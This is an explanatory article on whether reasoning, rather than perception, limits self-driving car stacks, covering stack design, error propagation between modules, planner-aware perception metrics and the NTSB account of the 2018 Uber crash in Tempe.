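# Is Reasoning the Bottleneck in Autonomous Driving? How to Find What Limits a Coupled Perception, Prediction, Planning and Decision System

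## The driving stack and the claim that reasoning limits it

In a self-driving car, software does the driving, either supervised by a person who can take over or with nobody at the wheel. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual scale of automation. At Level 2, a driver supervises at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within set areas and conditions. Level 4 cars already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

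The driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into motion. A number of researchers and companies now say that reasoning has replaced detection as its weak part. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues this at greatest length. Reasoning here means inferring what the sensors do not directly show (a pedestrian's intention, a hazard behind a parked van, which rule applies) and using it to choose an action, whether or not the software produces any words. If the claim is right, money spent on better inference will prevent more failures than money spent on sharper sensors. Judging the claim takes some knowledge of what each part of the stack does.

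### An officer waves traffic through a red light

Suppose a car reaches a junction where the signal is red but a police officer is waving traffic through. Section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires drivers to obey the signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. Most learner drivers can follow this rule. Officials from four city police forces said driverless cars do not always do so, in interviews with the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American policing organisation, for its report *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025).

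Perception, the first stage, uses camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar echoes to detect, classify and track what is around the car. Its output is essentially a list of objects. An entry might identify a van, give its position and speed, and match it to the van detected a tenth of a second ago. The list also includes the colour of the traffic signal. In the officer scene, it should contain a red light, some waiting cars and a person in the carriageway. It can also record that the person is a police officer sweeping an arm forwards, but only if the engineers gave the list a field for this. Otherwise, the later stages don't receive the gesture, even if the camera captured it clearly.

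Prediction takes the list, usually together with a map, and forecasts what each road user will do in the next few seconds. The cross traffic is hard to forecast here because those drivers have a green light but the officer is holding them back. A model that relies heavily on signal colour will wrongly predict that they will pull out.

Decision is the choice of manoeuvre, such as whether to stay behind the line or go. Planning then computes the path and speed that carry out the manoeuvre. Terms vary, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the first behaviour planning and the second trajectory planning. It places route planning, which chooses the streets and does not depend on other traffic, before both. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, outputs a trajectory of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. Control, the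 last module, turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

Suppose the car stops at the line and stays there while the officer waves it through. The log will show a wrong decision, because the car should have gone. But if the decision module received only "red light" and "pedestrian in road", then stopping was a good response to its input, and the error occurred upstream.

Reading the gesture is hard. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested general-purpose vision-language models on classifying traffic gestures, without training them for the task. They reached F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39, against 0.70 for an expert baseline (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications). These were models from early 2025, not the detector of a working robotaxi, so the scores don't measure how often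 a Waymo misreads a police officer. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), which describes one set of acted gestures and one from real streets, still finds that reading gestures by vision alone is too unreliable for safety-critical decisions.

The example also shows why engineers call the modules coupled. Each module's output is the next one's input, so the decision module cannot use anything perception omits. Engineers also tune the later modules around the typical errors of the earlier ones, for instance by making them ignore detections that flicker, and a better detector can make that tuning unsuitable. The car's movement also changes the input to perception. If the car creeps forward, its cameras get a different view, and the officer and the cross traffic may respond.

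### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action designs

A modular stack separates the steps and connects them through interfaces that engineers design by hand. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), these hand-made interfaces and rules often break down in unusual scenes, and perception errors pass to later steps. But when a modular stack fails, an investigator can check the log to see what perception reported.

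An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a trajectory, with or without intermediate outputs. Most are trained largely to imitate the trajectories of human drivers in recordings. Using a single network removes the hand-made interfaces, but it also removes the place where an engineer would look for the reason behind a manoeuvre. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticises models that go from vision to action without language for this reason.

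One answer is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and text and outputs driving actions. It often includes explicit reasoning, written out as text or structured steps before the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* treats the whole task as one sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, the written reasoning and the trajectory, in that order, with each part conditioned on everything before it. In the officer scene, the text could give the officer as the reason for going, but the trajectory might not follow the text.

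Adding language to a driving model does not by itself make it follow rules reliably. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) studies ordinary red lights, where no officer is directing traffic. Braking for a signal and pulling away from it add little to the average error that imitation training minimises, so VLA models learn them poorly. *RedLight-VLA* reweighted the training and added outputs that report the state of the light and the stop line. Overshooting the line at red fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Officers overriding a light must be much rarer in driving recordings than ordinary red lights.

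Hu and colleagues also separate VLA models that drive directly from dual systems, in which a slow language model gives guidance and a faster planner produces the motion. Waymo's design, as described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), is a dual system. A quick encoder fuses the sensor data into objects, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, a decoder uses both to forecast and to propose trajectories, and a separate layer checks each proposal. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear. The encoder detects room to pass, but the language model can signal the car to turn round. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe their systems in similar terms.

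A single network may have no clear boundary between perception and decision, but the two abilities are still distinct. We can ask whether the network detected the officer, and whether the car would have gone if the network had detected the officer, even if nobody can point to the module responsible.

### What counts as reasoning

The word covers several abilities, and a car could have one of them without the rest.

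The most familiar kind of reasoning is inferring hidden facts and intentions, such as whether a man in the road is directing traffic or hailing a taxi. Yu and colleagues write that when a ball rolls into the street, the car should infer that a child may follow, and slow down before any child is visible. They also mention a car ahead braking sharply, which is evidence of a hazard that the following car's sensors cannot detect.

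The driving software also needs a way to determine which rule takes precedence. It might identify what the officer wants with certainty and still keep the car stopped because it doesn't rank an officer above a signal. Yu and colleagues propose an order of authority with the human officer first, then the traffic signal, then map data. This order is easy to write down, but the number of exceptions makes the problem difficult. For example, a driver must let an ambulance through even if that means breaking an ordinary traffic rule.

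The car must also choose its actions in interactive scenarios, where other road users' behaviour depends on what it does. When the car merges into dense traffic, a gap may open only because it has begun to move over, so a forecast that treats the other drivers' paths as fixed will not predict the gap. At the junction with the police officer, the officer might respond to the car creeping forward by waving it on more vigorously or by raising a palm to stop it.

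Evidence about one of these abilities does not necessarily apply to another. A robotaxi that merges clumsily may read gestures well, and a short list of priorities might correct its errors about what takes precedence without helping it anticipate that a child may follow a ball into the road.

Definitions in the literature are often even wider. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the inference of spatial relationships as reasoning, along with intent, context, consequences and decisions. Yu and colleagues list seven "reasoning challenges". One is combining camera, lidar and radar signals, and another includes coping with fog and failed sensors. Many engineers would call both perception problems. A wider definition counts more failures as failures of reasoning, and if it is wide enough, the claim that reasoning limits driving becomes true by definition and useless for deciding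 what to build.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the part whose improvement would reduce failures most, given the present quality of the other parts. If F is the number of failures per million miles and qᵢ is the quality of part i, the bottleneck is the part with the largest −∂F/∂qᵢ at today's values. Quality has no common unit across parts, so in practice we can compare how many failures the same amount of engineering effort would remove if spent on each part.

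This is not the same as the part that reviewers blame most often. In an invented example of 100 failures, reviewers blame the last module whose output was wrong.

| What would have prevented the failure | Failures | Reviewers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Better perception only | 30 | Perception |
| Either better perception or a better decision | 40 | Decision |
| A better decision only | 20 | Decision |
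| Only both together | 10 | Decision |

Of the 100 failures, 70 are labelled as decision failures and 30 as perception failures. Yet perfect perception would prevent 70 failures, and perfect decision-making only 60. The difference comes from the second row, where either repair would prevent the failure but the label records only one. For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, perception reports the pedestrian half a second late, and the car has not slowed for the van. Once perception is perfect, better decisions would prevent all 30 remaining failures, so decision becomes the bottleneck.

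Software engineers have met the same problem in systems unrelated to driving. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) studied a program that captions photographs by detecting objects, composing sentences and ranking them. Errors in such a chain are hard to pin on one step, partly because they propagate non-monotonically, so improving one step can make the final result worse. The study therefore had people correct each step's output by hand and measured the effect on the caption. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) examines one of the failures, a photograph captioned "A blender sitting on top of a cake", and finds some fault with every step. It then asks which component to improve first on a limited budget, a question that counting faults cannot answer.

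Crashes by human drivers offer a rough parallel. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, reviewed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes. Errors of sensing and perceiving alone accounted for 23%, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. The institute concluded that better perception and freedom from incapacity would leave about two-thirds of crashes in place. That supports the view that perception is not enough, but the 23% includes only crashes in which nothing else went wrong. Perfect perception would also have prevented some crashes that combined late recognition with excess speed, as in the second row of the table. Human eyes and attention also fail in different ways from lidar.

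### The claim of Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues argue that the main limit on autonomous driving is shifting from perception and control to "a deficit in robust and generalizable reasoning". They divide driving into three levels. The sensorimotor level covers detecting objects and operating the pedals and steering. The egocentric reasoning level covers interacting directly with what is nearby, such as braking behind a slowing car, steering round an obstacle or parking. The social-cognitive level covers situations where the car must draw on common sense, law and other people's intentions, such as the ball and the child, right of way at a junction without signals, and merging into dense traffic. They say current systems have the foundations of the first two levels, and that the third is the barrier to Level 4 automation and beyond.

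The survey is helpful as a map of the abilities involved, but its account of current systems fits Waymo badly. It describes them as Level 2 and 3, while Waymo's cars run at Level 4 without drivers. One could reply that Waymo does so only in chosen cities and with remote assistance, meaning staff who respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a path without steering it directly. The survey's claim would then be weaker, because the barrier would be to running at Level 4 everywhere rather than to reaching Level 4 at all.

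The survey's wording also varies in strength. In one place it says the bottleneck "no longer lies in perceptual capability". Elsewhere it does "not claim that perception and control have been fully solved", and it calls reasoning "one of the key constraints" because, in complex and rare situations, weak reasoning can amplify perception errors, conflicts between rules, and uncertainty about other road users. The second version is much easier to defend, but if weak reasoning does harm by amplifying perception errors, better perception would also prevent some of the same failures. It is an open question which improvement would prevent more.

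The survey's traffic officer example has a similar gap. In its version, the officer signals stop while the light is green, and the survey calls the difficulty "not perceptual but decision-theoretic". That is true once the car has recognised the officer and read the arm signal, but Bossen's results suggest that this step can't be assumed. The ball, the officer and the merge illustrate what reasoning would be good for, but they cannot show how often its absence causes failures. For that, the survey relies on earlier reviews and on test records from Waymo and Cruise.

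The view has wide support. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) opens by identifying decisions in rare situations, not perception, as the bottleneck, and Huang and colleagues call reasoning essential in such situations. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a "reasoning gap" in end-to-end models, and when NVIDIA introduced a successor, it said that rare events require more than object detection and motion prediction. Teslarati's *Tesla AI Head says future FSD feature has already partially shipped* reports that Elon Musk has promised Tesla's driving software will reason about where to park. Electrek (2026) notes that Musk described version 14.3, which was expected to improve reasoning, as the one where "the last big piece of the puzzle finally lands". NVIDIA and Tesla both have products to sell, so their statements are better evidence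 of where they are investing than of what causes failures. Waymo uses a language model for scenes like the one with the officer but also calls several kinds of sensor indispensable.

### Rare situations and two kinds of test

Nearly everyone who makes the claim confines it to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common at fleet scale. A thousand kinds of event that each occur once in a million miles will together occur once in a thousand miles. Wagner and colleagues point out that ordinary driving gives little scope for reasoning, since holding a lane at constant speed needs no explanation. But rare situations aren't always hard to reason about. Huang and colleagues include an unusual scene in their collection only if it changes what the car must do, and one of their categories is degraded perception.

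Developers test driving systems in two ways. An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with a recording. A closed-loop test lets the system drive, on the road or in simulation, so that its actions change what happens next. Waymo likens an open-loop test to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. At the officer's junction, an open-loop test can show that the planned path differs from a human driver's, but not that hesitating would have made the officer wave again or that a bold start would have put the car in the way of another coming from the side. Some simulators fall between the two types, where the car under test moves freely while everyone else follows the recording. Such a test may catch a failure to brake, but it is nearly worthless for judging a merge.

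### Questions to ask of a single failure

Someone with the record of one failure can get a long way with these questions, in this order:

1. Did perception detect the relevant fact in time, with enough distance left to act on it?
2. Was the forecast adequate? It need not have been exact, only good enough for a sensible choice.
3. Was a good action available that the system did not choose?

A failure counts most clearly against reasoning when the answer to all three questions is yes. If the answer to the first is no, reasoning may still be at fault, because the car may have had grounds for caution even without the missing fact. For example, it may be unable to see a pedestrian behind a van but still able to see the van. A poor forecast can also be a failure of reasoning, since predicting what a person will do often means inferring what that person wants.

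In one case in PERF's report, Deputy Chief Nicole Jones of the San Francisco police described motorcycle officers holding traffic at a junction for a motorcade. A Waymo stopped, then drove around the officer into the motorcade's lane. The car plainly had a good action available, which was to stay where it was. The stop suggests that perception had registered something in the way, but it may have registered only a motorcycle and not the officer's instruction. We can't answer the first question without the car's logs.

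Successes can be as hard to interpret as failures. Brad Templeton (2019), in *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic*, posted a company video of a car doing what a police officer directed at a junction. A commenter pointed out that the cross traffic had already cleared and a car in the next lane had set off, so the Waymo might have gone without understanding the officer's signal. Templeton added an unconfirmed report that the car had also waited for a remote operations centre to agree.

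The available evidence answers these questions unevenly. Reports of disengagements, the switches from automated to manual driving during testing, cover many events but give each only a short label. Recall filings and crash investigations cover fewer cases in more detail. Oracle substitution replaces one module's output with ground truth in simulation and counts the failures that disappear. It comes closest to measuring a bottleneck as defined above, provided the simulator resembles the road. Tests in interactive traffic and on collections of rare scenes measure particular abilities, and experiments that add explicit reasoning to a model can show whether it changes the driving. There is also evidence that the limit lies instead in the sensors, the training data, or the onboard computing time, since a model may reach the right answer after the car has passed the junction.

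## How an error passes from perception to decision

The simplest model of error in a driving stack assumes that modules fail independently and that all of them must be right. If perception, prediction, decision and planning are each right 99% of the time, all four are right 0.99⁴ of the time, or about 96%, so the stack errs about four times as often as any one module. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) give compounding errors and information loss between modules as reasons to train a single network instead. They assert that errors compound but do not measure it, since their experiments concern how one network improves with more data.

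Multiplying the modules' success rates gives the stack's overall success rate only if their errors are independent, and they rarely are. Rain at night blurs the camera image and makes pedestrians run, so perception and prediction tend to fail in the same scenes. If all four modules failed in the same 1% of scenes, the whole stack would be right 99% of the time. Clustered errors raise the overall success rate, but they also mean that when perception fails, the later modules are at their least reliable and unlikely to correct the error.

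Errors can also cancel, because engineers tune later modules around earlier ones. If a detector places the car ahead half a metre too near and the planner compensates by keeping half a metre less distance, the real gap is correct. If someone then corrects only the detector, the gap becomes half a metre too short.

Most errors, though, do nothing. A detector that runs ten times a second and gets 1% of its frames wrong produces six bad frames a minute, and the tracker bridges nearly all of them. A more useful formula is

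failure rate = Σₑ (rate of error e) × P(failure | e)

where the sum runs over kinds of error. The chain model sets the second factor to 1 for every error. In reality it is close to zero for a phantom car in a distant car park and close to one for a missed lorry straight ahead, so the number of errors says little until we know which ones they are.

### A forecast that leaves out the unlikely case

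A stack can also fail when every module works correctly. Suppose the prediction module gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 0.2 probability of crossing. If she crosses and the car continues, the probability of a collision is 0.3, and a collision carries a loss of 1,000 in some common unit. Slowing carries a loss of 5 from delay and discomfort and, for simplicity, removes the risk. Continuing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60, so the car should slow.

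Now suppose the interface between prediction and decision can carry only one future per road user. Prediction passes on the most likely one, "stays", which will prove right four times in five. The decision module computes a cost of 0 for continuing and 5 for slowing, so the car continues. Although the forecast was the best single guess and the decision had the lowest cost given that forecast, the average cost per encounter is 55 units higher than if the car had slowed.

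The break-even probability p* is the point at which the two actions cost the same:

p* × 0.3 × 1,000 = 5, so p* = 5/300 ≈ 1.7%

If slowing only halved the risk of a collision, the threshold for slowing would be 3.3%. Both thresholds are far below 50%, where the most likely future changes from "stays" to "crosses". The single-future stack therefore makes the wrong choice for any pedestrian whose chance of crossing is between 1.7% and 50%.

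Passing on several predicted futures helps only if they include the ones that matter. A module that keeps the six most likely paths may drop an important one with a probability of 2%. The size of an error in a probability is also a poor guide to its effect. If the car's threshold for slowing lies between 1% and 3%, reporting 5% instead of 20% is harmless, but reporting 1% instead of 3% makes the car continue when it should slow.

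Overestimating a probability can also lead to a bad decision. If the true chance is 0.5% but the predicted chance is 2%, the car accepts a penalty of 5 to avoid an expected penalty of 1.5, and beside a busy pavement it will do so for everyone it passes. Developers therefore have a reason to filter out small probabilities.

It is hard to say whether this is a failure of reasoning, because the stack had predicted that she might cross and the interface then discarded that prediction. A more accurate detector or a better decision module would not help until engineers changed what the prediction module passes on.

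### Which perception errors change the plan

Standard scores for object detectors ignore consequences. Under average precision, the usual score, a detector that always reports a phantom car directly ahead does about as well as one that reports it 30 metres behind, as Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out. They proposed to run a planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and to measure how far the plan moves. Their planner is a neural network that gives, for each moment in the next few seconds, a probability for every 30-centimetre square the car might occupy. The score, called PKL, is

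PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x at t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t+Δ | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. A detector scores zero if it is perfect or if its mistakes don't change the plan.

On nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to. Where PKL and the standard scores differed, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

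Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that how much a perception error changes the plan is a poor measure of its harm. A falsely detected cone may send the car on a wide but harmless detour, while an error that shifts the path only slightly may make the car hit a real cone. They therefore examine the values the planner assigns to actions.

Let U(s, a) be the value of action a when the world is in state s. A planner that maximises expected value weights U by the probability of each state and adds up. Mathematically this is an inner product, ⟨μ, U_a⟩, between the probability distribution μ and the value function of the action. Let a* be the action that is best given the true distribution μ_p, and let a be some alternative. If perception supplies μ_q instead, the planner's preference for a* over a changes by

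Δξ = ⟨μ_q − μ_p, U_a* − U_a⟩

An inner product depends only on the part of one vector that lies along the other. The perception error μ_q − μ_p therefore splits into a planning-critical error along U_a* − U_a, which accounts for the entire change in preference, and a planning-invariant error perpendicular to U_a* − U_a, which has no effect on the comparison, however large it is.

Li and Yang illustrate this with a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 6-metre road with a cone ahead. The cone is between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, but perception places it between 0 and 1 metre left. Driving on has a value of −10 if the cone is in the car's path and 0 otherwise, while hard braking always has a value of −5. Driving on is therefore better by 5 given the cone's true position, but braking appears better by 5 given the perceived one. The planning-critical part of the error, which reverses the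 choice, makes up 33.3% of the error's squared size, and the planning-invariant part, which has no effect on the choice, makes up 66.6%.

The same example also shows that the size of a position error is a poor guide to its effect on planning. Had perception put the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right, it would have been wrong by 5 metres instead of 2, but the inner product would have been zero and the whole error planning-invariant. The car would correctly have driven on and missed the cone.

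Their metric, TIP, is the largest fall in preference for a* against any alternative the planner considers:

TIP = minₐ Δξ(a*, a)

Ten human drivers judged 258 pairs of road scenes in which TIP, PKL and two other detection scores ranked the perception errors differently. The drivers sided with TIP over the standard nuScenes score in 82% of cases, over a score that gives nearby objects more weight in 66%, and over PKL in 61%. The last margin is modest, and the drivers were judging how bad an error looked, not whether it had led to a crash.

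When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes over its data, its nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh pass. The later training improved the detector in ways that did little to help this planner.

A simulated test also removed a stationary obstacle from the input of a car travelling at 14 metres a second, which needs about 30 metres to stop. Under PKL, the penalty for the miss increases as the obstacle gets closer. Under TIP, it is highest at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 the car would hit the obstacle even if the detector reported it. That is right for a single instant, but an obstacle now 20 metres away was 30 metres away less than a second ago. If the detector could have found it then, missing it had already made the collision unavoidable.

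Li and Yang acknowledge that results hold only for the planner used. In the pedestrian example, a planner that receives only the most likely future continues whether the chance of crossing is 0.4 or zero. Any perception error that moves the probability within that range would score as harmless, although it could be critical for a planner that weighs the risk. Improving the decision module can therefore raise the measured value of better perception, and a team that ranks perception errors with a crude planner may conclude too early that its perception is good enough.

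Perception errors that score well on standard metrics can still make a simulated car crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They first tuned their stack until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of realistic detector errors per scenario, then ran the search on two planners in five scenarios. In a left turn across traffic, the search found a collision with one missed detection against 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres. Most of the crash-causing inputs scored higher than 99% of the real detector's outputs on nuScenes.

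How often this happens on the road is unknown. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to the errors they found, most of the crashes quickly disappeared, so each dangerous combination of errors covers only a small range of values. But there may be a great many such combinations, and they could not estimate the total probability. In some of the attacks, a run of small position errors in the same direction pulled the tracker's estimate away from the real vehicle. Independent errors of the same size would largely have averaged out.

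### Forecasts made from real detections

Research on prediction has mostly avoided the problem by testing on clean data. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's public forecasting dataset, explains that offline labelling software produces better tracks because it isn't limited by an onboard computer, so forecasting research can focus on how road users interact rather than on sensor noise. Such data is suitable for studying interaction, but it doesn't show how a forecaster performs with the noisier tracks it would receive in a car.

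*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) tested two forecasting models trained on clean nuScenes tracks, LaPred and AgentFormer, on the output of real detectors and trackers. Its main score, forecasting average precision, counts a forecast as correct only if the vehicle's detected position is within 2 metres of its true position and the best of the forecast paths ends within 4 metres of where the vehicle ended up. The score also penalises missed and phantom vehicles.

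| Input to the forecaster | LaPred | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 0.343 |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0.730 | 0.317 |
| Best lidar detector for that model | 0.317 | 0.112 |
| Camera detectors | 0.142–0.198 | 0.042–0.069 |

With real lidar detections, LaPred lost more than half its score and AgentFormer about two-thirds. Part of that loss is a failure of perception, because no model can forecast the path of a vehicle that the detector missed. For the vehicles the best lidar detector found, LaPred's error at the end of the path rose from 2.3 to 2.9 metres, or about 26%. This increase is a better measure of how bad input affects a forecast, though it may understate the effect if detected vehicles are also easier to forecast.

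When Xu and colleagues injected one kind of error at a time, position errors did the most damage and swapped identities did less. A forecaster infers speed and heading from a short history of positions, so small position errors can become large forecast errors several seconds ahead. If two positions half a second apart are each off by 30 centimetres in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 1.2 metres a second, and a straight-line forecast is wrong by almost 5 metres after four seconds. Swapped identities can still matter locally. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) shows that forecasts got worse in crowded scenes where a real tracker confused one road user with another.

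Xu and colleagues trained LaPred on the kind of imperfect tracks a forecaster actually receives, but gained only 0.022 on the best lidar input. One reason they give is that the detector makes fewer mistakes on the scenes it was trained on, so the forecaster is trained on milder errors than it will meet in use. Fine-tuning on detected tracks has since brought larger gains in at least one forecasting competition, so the gap can be narrowed.

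Training perception and prediction together did not close the gap either. LaPred scored 0.143 when given detections from UniAD, an end-to-end model, with no adaptation, while UniAD's own forecasts scored 0.117. UniAD had a lower average distance error for the vehicles it had detected, at 1.8 metres against 2.5, so the ranking depends on the metric. These models are from 2023, but *PPT* (2024), a later paper on training forecasters, still stated that jointly trained models were weaker than modular ones and that it was unclear how to handle perception errors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds that benchmarks tend to either test prediction in isolation or score overall driving and overlook prediction.

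These results complicate the claim that reasoning is the bottleneck. A forecast that fails on the road may look like poor inference about other people's intentions, even though the same model would have got it right with accurate positions. But better perception would not have fixed every forecast, since even with perfect input LaPred scored 0.757 and AgentFormer only 0.343.

### Late outputs and feedback

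An output can be correct and still arrive too late. If the stack takes 0.3 seconds to get from camera image to brake command, a car at 45 mph travels 6 metres in that time. Engineers compensate by projecting every object forward to the present, but this introduces forecasting errors.

Some delay is deliberate. Suppose a tracker waits for three detections in a row, 0.1 seconds apart, before it reports an object. This filters out many false detections, but it delays the report of every real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. An engineer reading the log could describe the perception module as either slow or cautious.

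Errors also travel backwards, because the car's movement determines what its sensors record next. Suppose a model adds 1 centimetre of sideways error every tenth of a second, and each step also multiplies the existing deviation by a factor g. After n steps the deviation is

eₙ = (1 cm) × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

If the model steers back towards the lane centre, with g = 0.9, the deviation levels off at 10 centimetres. If an off-centre view makes its steering slightly worse, with g = 1.1, the car is 1.6 metres off after three seconds. In an open-loop test, every frame starts from the human driver's position, so both models have an error of 1 centimetre. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* similarly reports that two real models with identical prediction error on recorded data can differ dramatically in how well they drive.

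Feedback can also help. A car that slows for the pedestrian at the kerb gets more detections of her for each metre it travels, and a second later it may be clear that she is waiting for a bus. She may also react to the car slowing, in which case the forecast of her movement depends on the car's own plan.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal crash investigator, obtained the software's records, and its *Highway Accident Report* lets readers follow one error through the whole stack.

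| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
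| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. This error alone need not have been fatal, since a car should also avoid a bicycle or an unknown object.

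The misclassification affected the forecast because the software treated her as a new object whenever her classification changed, and ignored her earlier positions. With a single position it could not work out a speed, so it forecast that she would stay where she was. When she remained classified as a vehicle or bicycle long enough to build up some history, the software assigned her the goal of travelling along the traffic lane she was in. The forecast therefore alternated between her standing still and her moving parallel to the car, and neither would bring her into the car's path.

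She was in fact walking steadily across the road. Judging by the lane widths in the report, she moved roughly 4 metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. The software had received all the positions that showed this but had stopped using them.

If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her measured speed. But it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, says the design did not account for jaywalking. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing there between junctions.

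At 1.5 seconds the software again classified her as a stationary unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan could no longer avoid her. The software now detected an emergency, defined as a situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

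After that second, the software would brake at its maximum only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. Maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, so an alert sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her without the one-second delay in braking. It was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the car would have hit her at about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit the impact would have been at around 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would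 have achieved little.

### Which module was at fault

Each stage can be faulted. Perception never reached a stable, correct classification of the pedestrian. The rule that discarded her tracking history belonged to the boundary between tracking and prediction, so either team could have called it the other's responsibility. Prediction did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The decision logic took no precaution when the classification of an object in the road kept changing, although that instability was a reason to slow down, and it then withheld braking.

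The Tempe crash gives some support to the view that reasoning is the bottleneck, because the sensors detected the pedestrian in time and the failure was in what the software inferred. But the missing inference was simple. If the software had kept her past positions, extending her path in a straight line would have placed her in front of the car, without any need to understand her intentions. A better classifier might have done just as well by keeping one label on her throughout.

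Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, which would have prevented the crash. Unlike the software in the crash, this version kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking, and did not suppress emergency braking. The rerun included all these changes together, so it can't show which of them was enough.

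Safeguards outside the stack did not prevent the crash either. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When the British research centre Thatcham recreated the crash with a standard XC90, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

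The board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's light supervision of testing. It did not name any software module as a cause. Its task was to establish responsibility and prevent another crash, and an organisation that expects its software to make mistakes is responsible for the consequences.

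For an engineer, the question has no single answer, because any one of several repairs would probably have saved her: keeping her track history, classifying her consistently, predicting that she would cross, or having an attentive operator. Experiments that replace modules with perfect ones are meant to divide the credit among such overlapping repairs. An engineer in early 2018 who had to choose one repair would also have wanted to know how often each fault occurred on all the other trips, where nobody was hurt.

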